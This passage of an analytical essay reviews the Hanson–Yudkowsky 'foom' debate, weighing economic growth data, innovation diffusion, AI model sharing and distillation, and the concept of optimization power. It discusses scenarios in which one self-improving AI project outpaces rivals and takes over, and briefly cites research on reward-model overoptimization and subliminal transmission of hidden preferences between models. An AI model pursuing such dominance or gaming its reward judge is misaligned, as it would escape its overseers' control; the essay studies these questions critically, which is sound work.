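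Hanson described the same two forces in his IEEE Spectrum article, where he wrote that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas. In the equation, β stands for the first effect and S for the second. If better technology also supplied the researchers, as it would if AI did the research, S would rise with A. The result would then depend on the sizes of λ and β, which economists have since tried to estimate for AI research.

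### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Jones had used figures for whole economies, and his critics replied that these could mislead. The extra researchers might have gone into new kinds of product, while each product still had about as many researchers as before and improved just as fast. Bloom, Jones and colleagues checked this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) by looking at particular products as well as the whole economy.

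They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole American economy they took the growth of total factor productivity in each decade. To get the number of researchers, they divided spending on research and similar work by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. If Romer's equation were right, research productivity would be constant. They found the following:

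| What they studied | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold, about 5% a year |
| Chip density since the early 1970s | Up more than 18-fold | Down about 6.8% a year |
| Crop yields | Rising | Down about 5% a year |
| Individual firms | Rising on average | Down in more than 85% of the firms, about 10% a year on average |

They found declines similar to those for crops when they measured progress against cancer and heart disease by lives saved. They warned that their data on firms were worse than their data on individual products. The decline was also uneven, since research productivity for the whole economy rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s.

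Moore's law is the clearest case because the output is so regular. Chip density grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, and chip makers kept this up by employing more and more researchers. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by β times the growth rate of A. Research productivity for chips fell by about 6.8% a year, so β is about 6.8 divided by 35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density then makes the next one about 14% harder, which compounds to a factor of about eighteen over more than twenty doublings. For the whole economy, β is much larger. If total factor productivity grows by around 1.5% a year while research productivity falls by 5.1%, β is more than 3.

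The published version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), repeats the figure of 18 and concludes that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. A *Must-Read* post on the economics site Equitable Growth questioned this framing. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and the writer was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes many more people than the first doubling did. The writer also thought it odd to treat exponential growth as normal simply because the models are easy to write down.

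Other economists have since argued that productivity isn't exponential in the first place. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. A country that starts at 100 and adds 2 each year reaches 200 after fifty years, whereas one that grows by 2% a year reaches 269. He found that the size of the yearly addition had itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, came to the same view with data from several countries and added that professional forecasters' predictions also fit the additive pattern. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the 1995 papers.)

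The record of growth theory is therefore mixed, which bears on Hanson's claim that thousands of researchers had vetted these concepts. Economists did test Romer's equation, as they should have, and its prediction about research effort failed within five years. But Bloom and colleagues noted that the vast majority of growth papers from the decade before theirs still assumed constant research productivity. Some of those economists had reasons for keeping the assumption despite the failed test, such as the argument about new products. And in 2008 "the growth literature" contained both Romer's equation and Jones's, which make very different predictions about what happens when research effort rises. Economists had vetted the vocabulary of production functions and research effort quite well, but had not settled on one theory.

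### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson himself studied very long-run growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to 2000). He examined how well his picture of history as a few periods of steady growth fitted the figures.

Hanson used the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, with newer population figures for the time before 10,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so DeLong had worked it out from population by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. The older figures are therefore in effect population estimates.

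Hanson first added up four exponential curves and got a good fit, with an average error of 1.8%. The curve before the last, which doubled every 58 years, had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a simple sum allows. He then tried a formula with an adjustable number for how gradually one mode gives way to the next. This needed only three curves and had an average error of 1.7%. Hanson preferred this version, which gave the following modes:

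| Mode | Time to double | When it became dominant | Doublings while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Farming largely replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, and the change was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, and the shift to industry was gradual.

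Each mode grew roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be of similar size, and got a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past speed-up he copied. He tentatively explained such changes by suggesting that a faster way of growing might be possible only once the economy has reached a certain size or density, or a key technology has become cheap enough.

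His forecast changed quite a lot from one version to the next:

| When | Doubling time of the next mode |
|---|---|
| June 1998, first announcement | One month to four years |
| May 2000, sum of four curves | About two and a half weeks to four years |
| May 2000, preferred version | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | Days |
| 2008 | A week to a month |

The 1998 range comes from Hanson (1998), a mailing-list message in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. Hanson expected the change within about fifty years. In the December revision of Hanson (2000), he wrote that the data suggest the claim only "weakly".

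In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson says that the economy doubles about every 15 years and that past transitions made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. From this he infers that the next transition would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months. His range follows if one starts instead from 6.3 years, the doubling time his preferred model gave for an industrial mode that had not fully arrived.

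### How much weight the modes can bear

Hanson's preferred forecast depends on three speed-ups, and two of them are doubtful. The speed-up from brains to hunting compares the size of animals' brains with the size of the human economy, and Hanson himself said the two aren't directly comparable. The speed-up from farming to industry uses a figure of 6.3 years, which was partly a prediction. The third, from hunting to farming, relies on figures for the hunting era before 10,000 BC that came from only two population estimates.

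The prediction about industry has not done well so far. In Hanson's preferred model, the new mode overtakes the old one in 2020, when the economy should grow at about the average of their two rates, roughly 5.5% a year. The model implies that world output would rise almost fourfold between 2000 and 2025, but it only slightly more than doubled. Hanson did not rely on this part of the model in 2008, when he described growth since 1950 as steady.

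Hanson had tried a test of this kind in 2000. He refitted his models using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century with what happened. The sum of four curves predicted that output would rise 35-fold, very close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry forty years too late. He concluded that the models were less reliable about dates than about growth rates. The test is fair but limited, because Hanson had chosen the shape of the models after looking at the whole record, including the twentieth century.

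In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson compared his model with archaeological findings. Many researchers had believed that modern human behaviour emerged in a sudden burst about 50,000 years ago, whereas his model implied a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago. He welcomed new findings of stone-tipped spears some 200,000 years older than anyone had expected, and of a settlement in Jordan that was 20,000 years old but resembled much later ones. These findings count against a sudden burst, but they provide little evidence about doubling times, and a gradual beginning is also consistent with theories that have no separate growth modes. One reader complained that a change "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, since everyone who remembered it would be dead.

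When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials simply didn't continue, Hanson put the chance of that at about 1/4 to 1/2. He said it would be only one or two bits of surprise, about the same as getting one or two heads in a row from a fair coin. A pattern with a substantial chance of failing at the next step cannot alone justify giving foom a probability below 1%, so Hanson needed further reasons for a figure that low.

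### How innovations spread

Those reasons came mainly from diffusion. A new growth mode that doubled the economy every month would be a huge change even if everyone took part, but it would be a foom only if one project kept the gains to itself. Hanson thought information leaks too easily for that.

Zvi Griliches's "Hybrid Corn" (1957) is the classic economic study of diffusion. American farmers began adopting hybrid seed, which gives higher yields, in the 1930s. Griliches recorded the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each region, year by year, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. He described each curve by its starting date, steepness and ceiling, and looked for what made these differ between regions. In Iowa the share went from a tenth to nine tenths in about four years. Alabama reached a tenth roughly a decade after Iowa.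 Farmers switched faster where they had more to gain, and breeders and seed companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most.

Hybrid seed was known in the corn belt long before Alabama had seed it could use, because breeders had to develop varieties for each climate. Farmers also had to buy new seed every year, since the next generation of a hybrid yields less, and a company could sell the seed without revealing the parent lines. Griliches's curves fit the evidence very well, but they describe how customers adopt a product, not how competitors learn to make it.

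Lags between countries are much longer. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though the lag varied greatly and was shorter for newer technologies. They estimated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

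For a race between projects, the most relevant evidence is how quickly rival firms learn about each other's technology. Edwin Mansfield asked a hundred American companies about this in "How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?" (1985). Competitors generally knew about a decision to develop a new product within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year of its development. This strongly supports Hanson's view that secrets don't last, but a leak that takes a year would come far too late to help rivals in a foom that lasts a week.

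### Humans, farmers and industry

Hanson had a reason to think that leaks would keep pace with faster growth. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, he argued that the first to adopt each new growth mode have gained less over everyone else than the first adopters of the previous one. The first of his three explanations was about generations. With 25 years to a generation, the economy took about 9,000 generations to double in the hunting era, 36 in the farming era and less than one in the industrial era. If the leaders' head start lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, their descendants have fewer generations in each new era to outnumber everyone else.

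A creature that cannot teach a useful new trait can spread it only by having descendants who displace the others. Proto-humans could not pass their better brains to chimpanzees, so the innovation spread only as humans themselves spread. People can, however, copy farming and industry from one another. Finally, groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace each other. Britain began the industrial revolution but did not gain much over the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a great deal over outsiders.

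Hanson warned that the argument about generations is sensitive to how long a generation lasts. It would probably not carry over to software, which its owner can copy in minutes. He thought the other two trends were more robust, but the farming case has become weaker since he wrote. Ancient DNA shows that farming came to much of Europe largely with migrants from Anatolia, who did not mix much with the local hunters for a long time. The hunters could have learned to farm by watching their neighbours, but on the whole the farmers replaced them.

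One reader of the post also objected that farming and industry are easy to reverse-engineer, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the historical trend, and people can now check how much about an AI leaks in practice.

### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

To explain how his imaginary company UberTool might pull ahead, Hanson said that one tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. If A aids B, B aids C and C aids A, then improving any one of them can lead to further improvements in that same tool. Such loops are common and contribute to ordinary growth, but Hanson wrote that they usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had been strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

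Hanson's real test case was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which had a strong start. Engelbart knew in detail what the tools would look like, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked text. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at making tools.

Hanson did not think Engelbart's team had missed some crucial insight, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. This is learning by doing applied to a single team, which can get far less practice than everyone else combined.

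The case is good evidence that a head start in ideas doesn't by itself produce a takeover. It is only one case, though, and people still did all the thinking in Engelbart's loop. Better tools helped his staff write and share documents but didn't make them smarter.

Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. The gap grows if a few crucial choices determine quality, or if early wins make later ones easier. It shrinks if competitors need one another's products, share standards, or learn about one another's work. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He focused mostly on recursivity, which he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage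 than a human team with tools.

### Do AI programs share what they learn?

Yudkowsky answered the argument about leaks most directly on 3 December 2008, with a point about AI as it then existed. He asked whether a programmer could buy any standard store of learned content and plug it into a new system. Databases of chess games existed, but they held raw examples, and each new chess program had to learn from them again. Programmers found it easier to redo the learning from examples than to import the results from somebody else's program.

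He thought this had a deep cause. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same source code. Different designs raise the barrier further, and he found it hard to imagine any two of the designs at the AI conferences he had attended exchanging what they had learned. An improvement that one AI made to its own code would help it at once but would be hard to sell to an AI built differently, so gains would tend to stay where they arose. He allowed that AIs with the same architecture and programmers might share learned content with a fair amount of work, but said it was up to Hanson to show that the future would be different.

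Hanson replied three days later, in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that new technologies start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on one. He said researchers neglect compatibility because they want to write papers, while companies that sell software work much harder to match standards. He expected AI to need an enormous amount of content, and he thought that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share content. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

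Yudkowsky's description was fair in 2008 but no longer holds. Nearly all large language models now use variants of one design, the transformer, and many companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that contain everything a model has learned. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and continue the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and of six smaller models, which it had made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta further on text written by R1. Each smaller model combined what R1 had learned with what a model from Alibaba or Meta had learned, which is the kind of sharing Hanson expected.

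DeepSeek made the smaller models by distillation, in which developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker one to imitate them. This also works on a model whose weights are secret, as long as outsiders can put questions to it. In February 2026 Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models but does not publish their weights, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If the accusation is right, keeping code on a private server protects it less well than Hanson's reader supposed, at least once the company starts selling the product.

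However, developers mostly share learned content by copying a whole model or by training on text. They do not take a single concept out of one model and insert it into a model of a different design. In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of private languages quite well, including his exception for AIs with a common origin. Distillation between different models also resembles what he described as the normal practice in 2008, since the new model relearns from examples, though another AI now writes them.

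Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and this claim has held up less well than his forecast of sharing. Developers have built very capable systems by feeding huge amounts of text into a fairly simple architecture, without the hand-written facts of Cyc, the common-sense database he admired. But he also said in the comments that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and text written by people is such an inheritance.

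Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That is shorter than the year Mansfield found for ordinary industry, so the evidence favours Hanson on how fast AI developers catch up with one another. However, the estimate covers only models that companies had released. A project like UberTool, which sells nothing until it is ready to dominate, gives rivals no answers to train on and no weights to download. Rivals could still hire its staff, read its earlier papers or steal its files, but nobody has a good measure of how quickly that would let them catch up.

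Hanson expected AIs to trade their improvements freely and rise together. Yudkowsky disagreed, but thought that even then the barrier to passing those improvements to biological humans would be "essentially absolute", because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, and neurons would still fire at most a hundred or so times a second. In such an economy, he wrote, people would be like a country that cannot adopt any of the new technologies. Hanson's cases of farming and industry do little to counter this argument, since in both of them the people who fell behind could learn what the leaders knew.

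## What Yudkowsky meant by optimization power

Hanson's concepts describe how much an economy can produce and how fast that amount grows. Yudkowsky was more interested in where good designs come from. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, his first reply to Hanson in June 2008, he wrote that Hanson looked at populations and their use of resources, while he himself looked at the "production of improbable patterns".

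Yudkowsky's example was a car. If you jumbled a car's parts at random, the result would almost never be a vehicle, let alone one as good as the original. Cars exist because designers searched through possible arrangements and kept the few that worked. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimization process. It hits very small targets in a large space of possible designs, as in invention, or possible futures, as in planning, and its preferences determine what counts as a target. Natural selection also qualifies, because it reliably produces efficient replicators although nobody intends them. Yudkowsky admitted that neither evolution nor people have fully consistent preferences, so the term describes them only approximately.

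Yudkowsky used these terms in June before he had properly explained them. He explained them in *Optimization* on 13 September and *Measuring Optimization Power* on 27 October.

### Counting in bits

To measure optimization power, one needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the process's own preferences, and some way of counting them. (If some outcomes are more likely than others to come about by accident, one weights them accordingly.) The formula is then

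optimization power = log2(number of possible outcomes ÷ number ranked at least as high as the one achieved)

The logarithm is the number of times we would have to halve the whole space to get down to the target, and each halving is one bit. Hitting a target that is one millionth of the space takes about 20 bits.

Suppose an engineer has 2^20 possible designs for a bridge, which is a little over a million, and settles on one that is among the best 1,024. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the calculation is

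log2(2^20 ÷ 2^10) = 10 bits

Someone picking designs at random would do as well as the engineer about once in 1,024 tries. If she had found the single best design, she would have scored 20 bits, the maximum for this space.

Scores on separate problems add up. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a puzzle with eight states and a machine that always leaves it in the best one. The machine scores 3 bits. With a second such puzzle, there are 64 combined states and the machine scores 6 bits. The commenter thought it odd that a machine should become more powerful just because it was given more puzzles. He suggested using "pressure" for what a process does on one occasion, and "power" for what one would expect it to do on such an occasion.

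### How the score depends on the space and the ranking

Now suppose that somebody adds another 2^20 designs to the engineer's list, all of them worse than the one she chose. They might be bridges made of cardboard. The list is twice as long, and the calculation becomes

log2(2^21 ÷ 2^10) = 11 bits

She has done the same work and chosen the same bridge, but she has gained a bit.

In most real cases, nobody can say which list of alternatives is the right one. Yudkowsky wrote that mixing up the parts of a car's air conditioner would give thousands of configurations, nearly all of them useless. A working air conditioner scores perhaps a dozen bits against that list, but far more against a list of all the ways to arrange its atoms. A commenter pointed out that many search spaces have no natural limit. For example, someone who wants to compress the human genome can look for the best program shorter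 than one gigabyte or shorter than ten. The choice probably makes no difference to the difficulty, but the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score.

Another commenter suggested giving simple possibilities much more weight than complicated ones, so that the extra nine gigabytes of programs would hardly count. This is only a partial solution, because one would still have to choose a language in which to measure simplicity.

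The problem disappears when we compare two processes that search the same list. If a second engineer finds a bridge among the best 64, she scores four bits more than the first. Adding the cardboard bridges raises both scores by one bit, so her lead stays the same. But Yudkowsky wanted to compare natural selection with human engineers, and both with a future AI, and these search very different spaces.

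The score also depends on how we rank the outcomes. A bridge that is among the best 1,024 for strength may be only average for cost, which would earn one bit. If we choose the ranking after seeing the outcome, any outcome can look highly optimized. Thirty coin flips will always produce some sequence of heads and tails, and if we then suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, we would credit it with 30 bits.

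Yudkowsky raised this problem himself, and answered that we should talk about a mind's goals only if this shortens our description of what happens. Stating which sequence of 30 coin flips the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, and so does reporting the flips, so the goal explains nothing. But if the same sequence came up ten times in a row, reporting all the flips would take 300 bits, while stating the goal once would take little more than 30. Hanson commented on *Optimization* that without limits on the possible preferences we might explain any behaviour as optimization, but that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the things we usefully call optimizers mostly have preferences that last longer than our observations of them.

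This seems a good answer if we only want to decide whether something has goals, but it doesn't determine which list of alternatives to use, and therefore how many bits to assign.

### What the score leaves out

Bits of optimization power do not measure how important an outcome is. Yudkowsky imagined a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, where nobody knows its current setting. Setting it to the right position takes one bit. A commenter gave the reverse example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. Even if the AI vaporizes the coin and then spends ages building an enormous power plant in space to check that the coin is gone, it has exerted at most about one bit.

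Bits of optimization power do not measure difficulty either. A reader called Toby compared two tasks that each require writing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so either one scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that plays a nice song. Many more sequences qualify, so the score is lower, even though this task takes talent and a child could do the first.

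Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only guess and learn whether each guess was right. He thought human "impressiveness" was a more complicated notion, which people should build on top of the simpler one. His reply is consistent, but he concedes a lot, because forecasting how soon an AI will find its next improvement requires knowing how hard the improvement is for that AI to find, which the formula does not give.

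He also wrote that for the vast majority of real problems nobody can calculate the exact score. He compared the score to ideal probabilistic reasoning, which nobody carries out exactly either, but which is the standard our rougher methods approximate.

### From power to intelligence

Hanson asked under the October post how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader pointed out that if the village idiot were told the password to a huge forgotten bank account, he could bring about things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

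Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is *efficient cross-domain* optimization, and he explained the phrase the next day. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* defines efficiency as optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. "Cross-domain" means that the process can handle many kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a person who watches both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess very well but could do nothing else. Natural selection works across domains, since it made both the bee and the beaver, and human engineers could not yet build a butterfly. But it works by running vast numbers of real experiments, so Yudkowsky called it stupid by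 human standards.

Hanson told Yudkowsky in a comment that dividing by resources "really won't do" and recommended using a production function instead. Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would measure the output when it was a hypothesis or a new drug. Economists can look up a price, he said, but an AI, like a hedge fund, would have to work out the value itself.

Yudkowsky was right that prices are no help here, but Hanson's objection to dividing results by resources was sound. The crudest search makes random guesses and keeps the best. The best of 1,024 guesses will usually be worth about 10 bits, and the best of a million about 20. That is roughly a hundredth of a bit per guess in the first case and a fifty-thousandth in the second, so the ratio rates the same method as less intelligent the longer it runs. Describing the method requires the whole curve of results against resources, not a single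 ratio. By November, when Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization efficiency", he meant such a curve, which is close to what Hanson had asked for.

### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky's argument about AI depends on distinguishing the object level, which is the things a process improves, from the meta level, which is the process that improves them. Cats and butterflies are on the object level, and natural selection is on the meta level. The rule of natural selection is roughly to copy with errors and keep whatever reproduces. A cat is far more complicated than this rule, but improving the cat doesn't change the rule. A cat's brain also learns, but what it learns is lost when the cat dies, so cats never accumulated much knowledge.

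Yudkowsky called a process's meta level protected if the process's products do not change the process. In human science, the protected level is the brain. One discovery leads to another, but the people who make them think with much the same brains as the first farmers. He remarked that the inventor of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewrite himself to follow it. Writing and the scientific method help people think, but he considered their effect on the brain itself shallow.

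One reader of the June post disagreed that the brain stays the same, pointing out that blind people learn to navigate by echoes, their visual cortex comes to process Braille, and a taxi driver's hippocampus expands. These changes are real, but they come from learning mechanisms the brain already had, which nobody has yet redesigned. Still, the examples show that the boundary is less sharp than the word "protected" suggests.

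Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in November, when he applied these concepts to the history of life. Sex was his clearest case of a change at the meta level, because it added a step to natural selection that could combine improvements from two different lines in one descendant. But he called it a matter of taste whether the first cells had changed the meta level, and when he came to DNA, he commented that "our abstractions are already breaking down".

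An AI that understood its own program and could rewrite all of it would have no protected level that did any optimizing. Its machine code and the laws of physics would still be fixed, but neither would do any design work. Yudkowsky considered this a break with everything since the first replicator. He did not object to ordinary forecasts for smaller changes. For example, he could well believe that a series of drugs that each raised people's intelligence by five IQ points would lead the economy to double about every seven years.

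### Velocity, slope, resources and efficiency

On 21 November Yudkowsky published two posts about speed. He used "optimization velocity" to mean how quickly a process makes improvements. For natural selection, he would measure this by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, not by the number of animals. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy and be 20% better at hunting. With a fixed supply of prey, there would be fewer wolves once the new kind had taken over, even though each one hunted better.

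He broke velocity down as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization slope | How many better designs lie near the current one, how much better they are and how easy they are to reach | The first cells opened up many new designs based on division of labour |
| Optimization resources | What the process has to search with | Individuals in a population, or computing power for a program |
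| Optimization efficiency | How much search a given amount of resources produces, drawn as a curve | Depends on how the process works, so sex would alter it |

A change in one can affect another. If a species evolves a better way to get food, more of its members can live on the same land, so this object-level improvement gives natural selection more individuals to act on. Slope can also produce acceleration on its own, if each discovery makes several more possible. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that growth can be exponential with a fully protected meta level, and he thought most of the history of life had followed this pattern.

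He offered one quantitative guess, that velocity would rise with the logarithm of population size when the population was too small for every possible mutation to turn up in each generation. He said he was "just sort of eyeballing" and not doing the mathematics, and that one could test the guess in a laboratory.

The reasoning can be reconstructed from random guessing, where the best of N guesses scores about log2(N) bits. Yudkowsky assumed that the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, so the number of mutations at least that good falls by the same factor with each fixed increase in benefit. The benefit of the best mutation is then proportional to its score in bits, and so to log(N). A population of a million would improve only about twice as fast as a population of a thousand.

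Biologists had already done this work. In "Beneficial Mutation–Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection" (2007), Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher calculated that in large asexual populations, the speed of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of population size. With Andrew Murray, in "The Speed of Evolution and Maintenance of Variation in Asexual Populations" (2007), they grew yeast at a range of population sizes and mutation rates and found that the results agreed with their theory. In much smaller populations, adaptation is limited mostly by the wait for useful mutations, and its speed is roughly proportional to population size. The guess was therefore good for large populations but wrong for small ones. Desai and his colleagues also reached the result by a different route. In their theory, large populations gain little from extra mutations mainly because lineages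 with different useful mutations compete with one another. They used ordinary population genetics, so their success shows that Yudkowsky's intuition was decent but is weaker evidence on whether anyone needs his concept.

### Folding the curve

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he should plot "optimization power in" against "optimized product out" instead of output against time. This graph would show how much improvement a process achieves for a given amount of search. He argued that over most of history, the optimization power going in stayed constant for long periods while the products improved at an accelerating rate, because one innovation opened the way to others.

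When an optimizer improves itself, the output of each round goes into the next. Yudkowsky called this recursion and described it as folding the graph in on itself. The outcome depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose an AI starts with 10 units of ability. If every round of work on itself adds 50%, it has 15 units after one round, 22.5 after two and about 577 after ten. But if the percentage gain halves each round (50%, then 25%, then 12.5%), it has 18.75 units after two rounds and 21.1 after three, and it never reaches 24.

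Yudkowsky knew about the second kind of case. In a comment to Hanson under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that most AIs would not take off, and that a process applied to itself can be stuck for a billion years if its output is flat or bounded. Self-optimizing compilers are stuck in this way. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler can be used on its own code. This makes it run faster, but it still produces the same translations, so a second pass gains nothing.

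He nevertheless held that self-improvement would either flatline or foom, and according to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he considered progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely. In June he had answered people who thought each further step might need exponentially more effort. He wrote that natural selection had applied roughly constant optimization power to our ancestors and did not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence.

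That is some evidence about the stretch from apes to humans, but little evidence about what comes after. A reader of the June post gave sorting as a reason for doubt. Computer scientists once sorted lists of n items with methods that took about n² steps, then found methods that take about n × log2(n), which is about 50,000 times fewer for a million items. No method that works by comparing items can improve on that by more than a small factor. It is unknown how far intelligence can improve before it hits a similar limit. Yudkowsky himself called the whole comparison with Earth's history "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

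The formula scores a result by the size of the target a process has hit, but the graph needs a measure of what goes in. Yudkowsky used "optimization power" for both. Nick Bostrom later used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) only for the effort that goes into improving a system. A commenter on the October post wrote that he had confused power with effort for years before he noticed the difference.

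### Attempts to make the concept exact

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already published a formal definition of intelligence, in "Universal Intelligence" (2007). They summed it up in words as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Yudkowsky quoted this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, shortly after his October posts. Their formula is

intelligence of an agent = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × expected reward

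K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. This handles the problem of the cardboard bridges, since adding endless complicated environments hardly changes the total. But no program can compute K in general, and K depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter's "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015) showed that this dependence makes the measure entirely subjective.

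Researchers can still approximate it. In "An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (2011), Legg and Joel Veness chose a simple programming language, generated random programs in it to serve as environments, and scored several learning programs on them. They called the result the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ. In the LessWrong discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one commenter called Yudkowsky's measure "of little practical use" and preferred AIQ. Another replied that Yudkowsky's score already reflects the use of resources such as computing time, because an AI that spends all its time calculating will achieve less.

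Others worked on defining an optimizer. Daniel Filan's "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers" (2018) points out that a bottle cap keeps water in a small region where it would otherwise be unlikely to stay, but it seems silly to call the cap an optimizer. Alex Flint's "The Ground of Optimization" (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of states from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A tree that keeps growing after losing a branch fits this definition, while a capped bottle does not, because spilled water won't go back in. Flint's definition doesn't require ranking every outcome, but it doesn't give a score in bits either.

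mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoped for something like Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which turned the vague idea of information into a quantity that engineers can measure in bits across very different settings. The post compares several proposals. A follow-up that August, "Optimisation Measures", lists properties that a good measure should have and argues that no measure can have all of them.

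Matt MacDermott and three colleagues then developed a related measure in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" (2024), based on how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal. This is much like Yudkowsky's test for whether talk of goals shortens a description. They tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. Tom Everitt and colleagues tested commercial language models in "Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" (2025). They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then checked how fully it used them in pursuit of a goal, and found that most models did not use them fully. This study measured how real systems use the abilities they have, while Yudkowsky's formula concerns the result they achieve.

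The closest thing to Yudkowsky's bits in practical use comes from research on training language models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), studied what happens when developers optimize a model harder and harder for a high score from an automatic judge. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable the model's answers are after optimization with how probable they were before. They optimized either by generating many answers and keeping the best or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence for a similar gain, so they concluded that the measure should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to put evolution, engineers and AI on one scale.

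The geneticist Motoo Kimura scored natural selection in bits long before Yudkowsky wrote. In "Natural Selection as the Process of Accumulating Genetic Information in Adaptive Evolution" (1961), he reasoned that when a gene variant spreads from a fraction p of the population to all of it, selection has accumulated log2(1/p) bits. A variant that starts in one copy out of 1,024 therefore adds 10 bits, as in the bridge example. Kimura estimated the rate at about 0.29 bits per generation and the total since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, at around 100 million bits. He derived the rate from an assumption about how many deaths selection can cause in a species each generation, rather than measuring it. No comparable figure seems to exist for the human economy, or for any AI that has worked on its own design.

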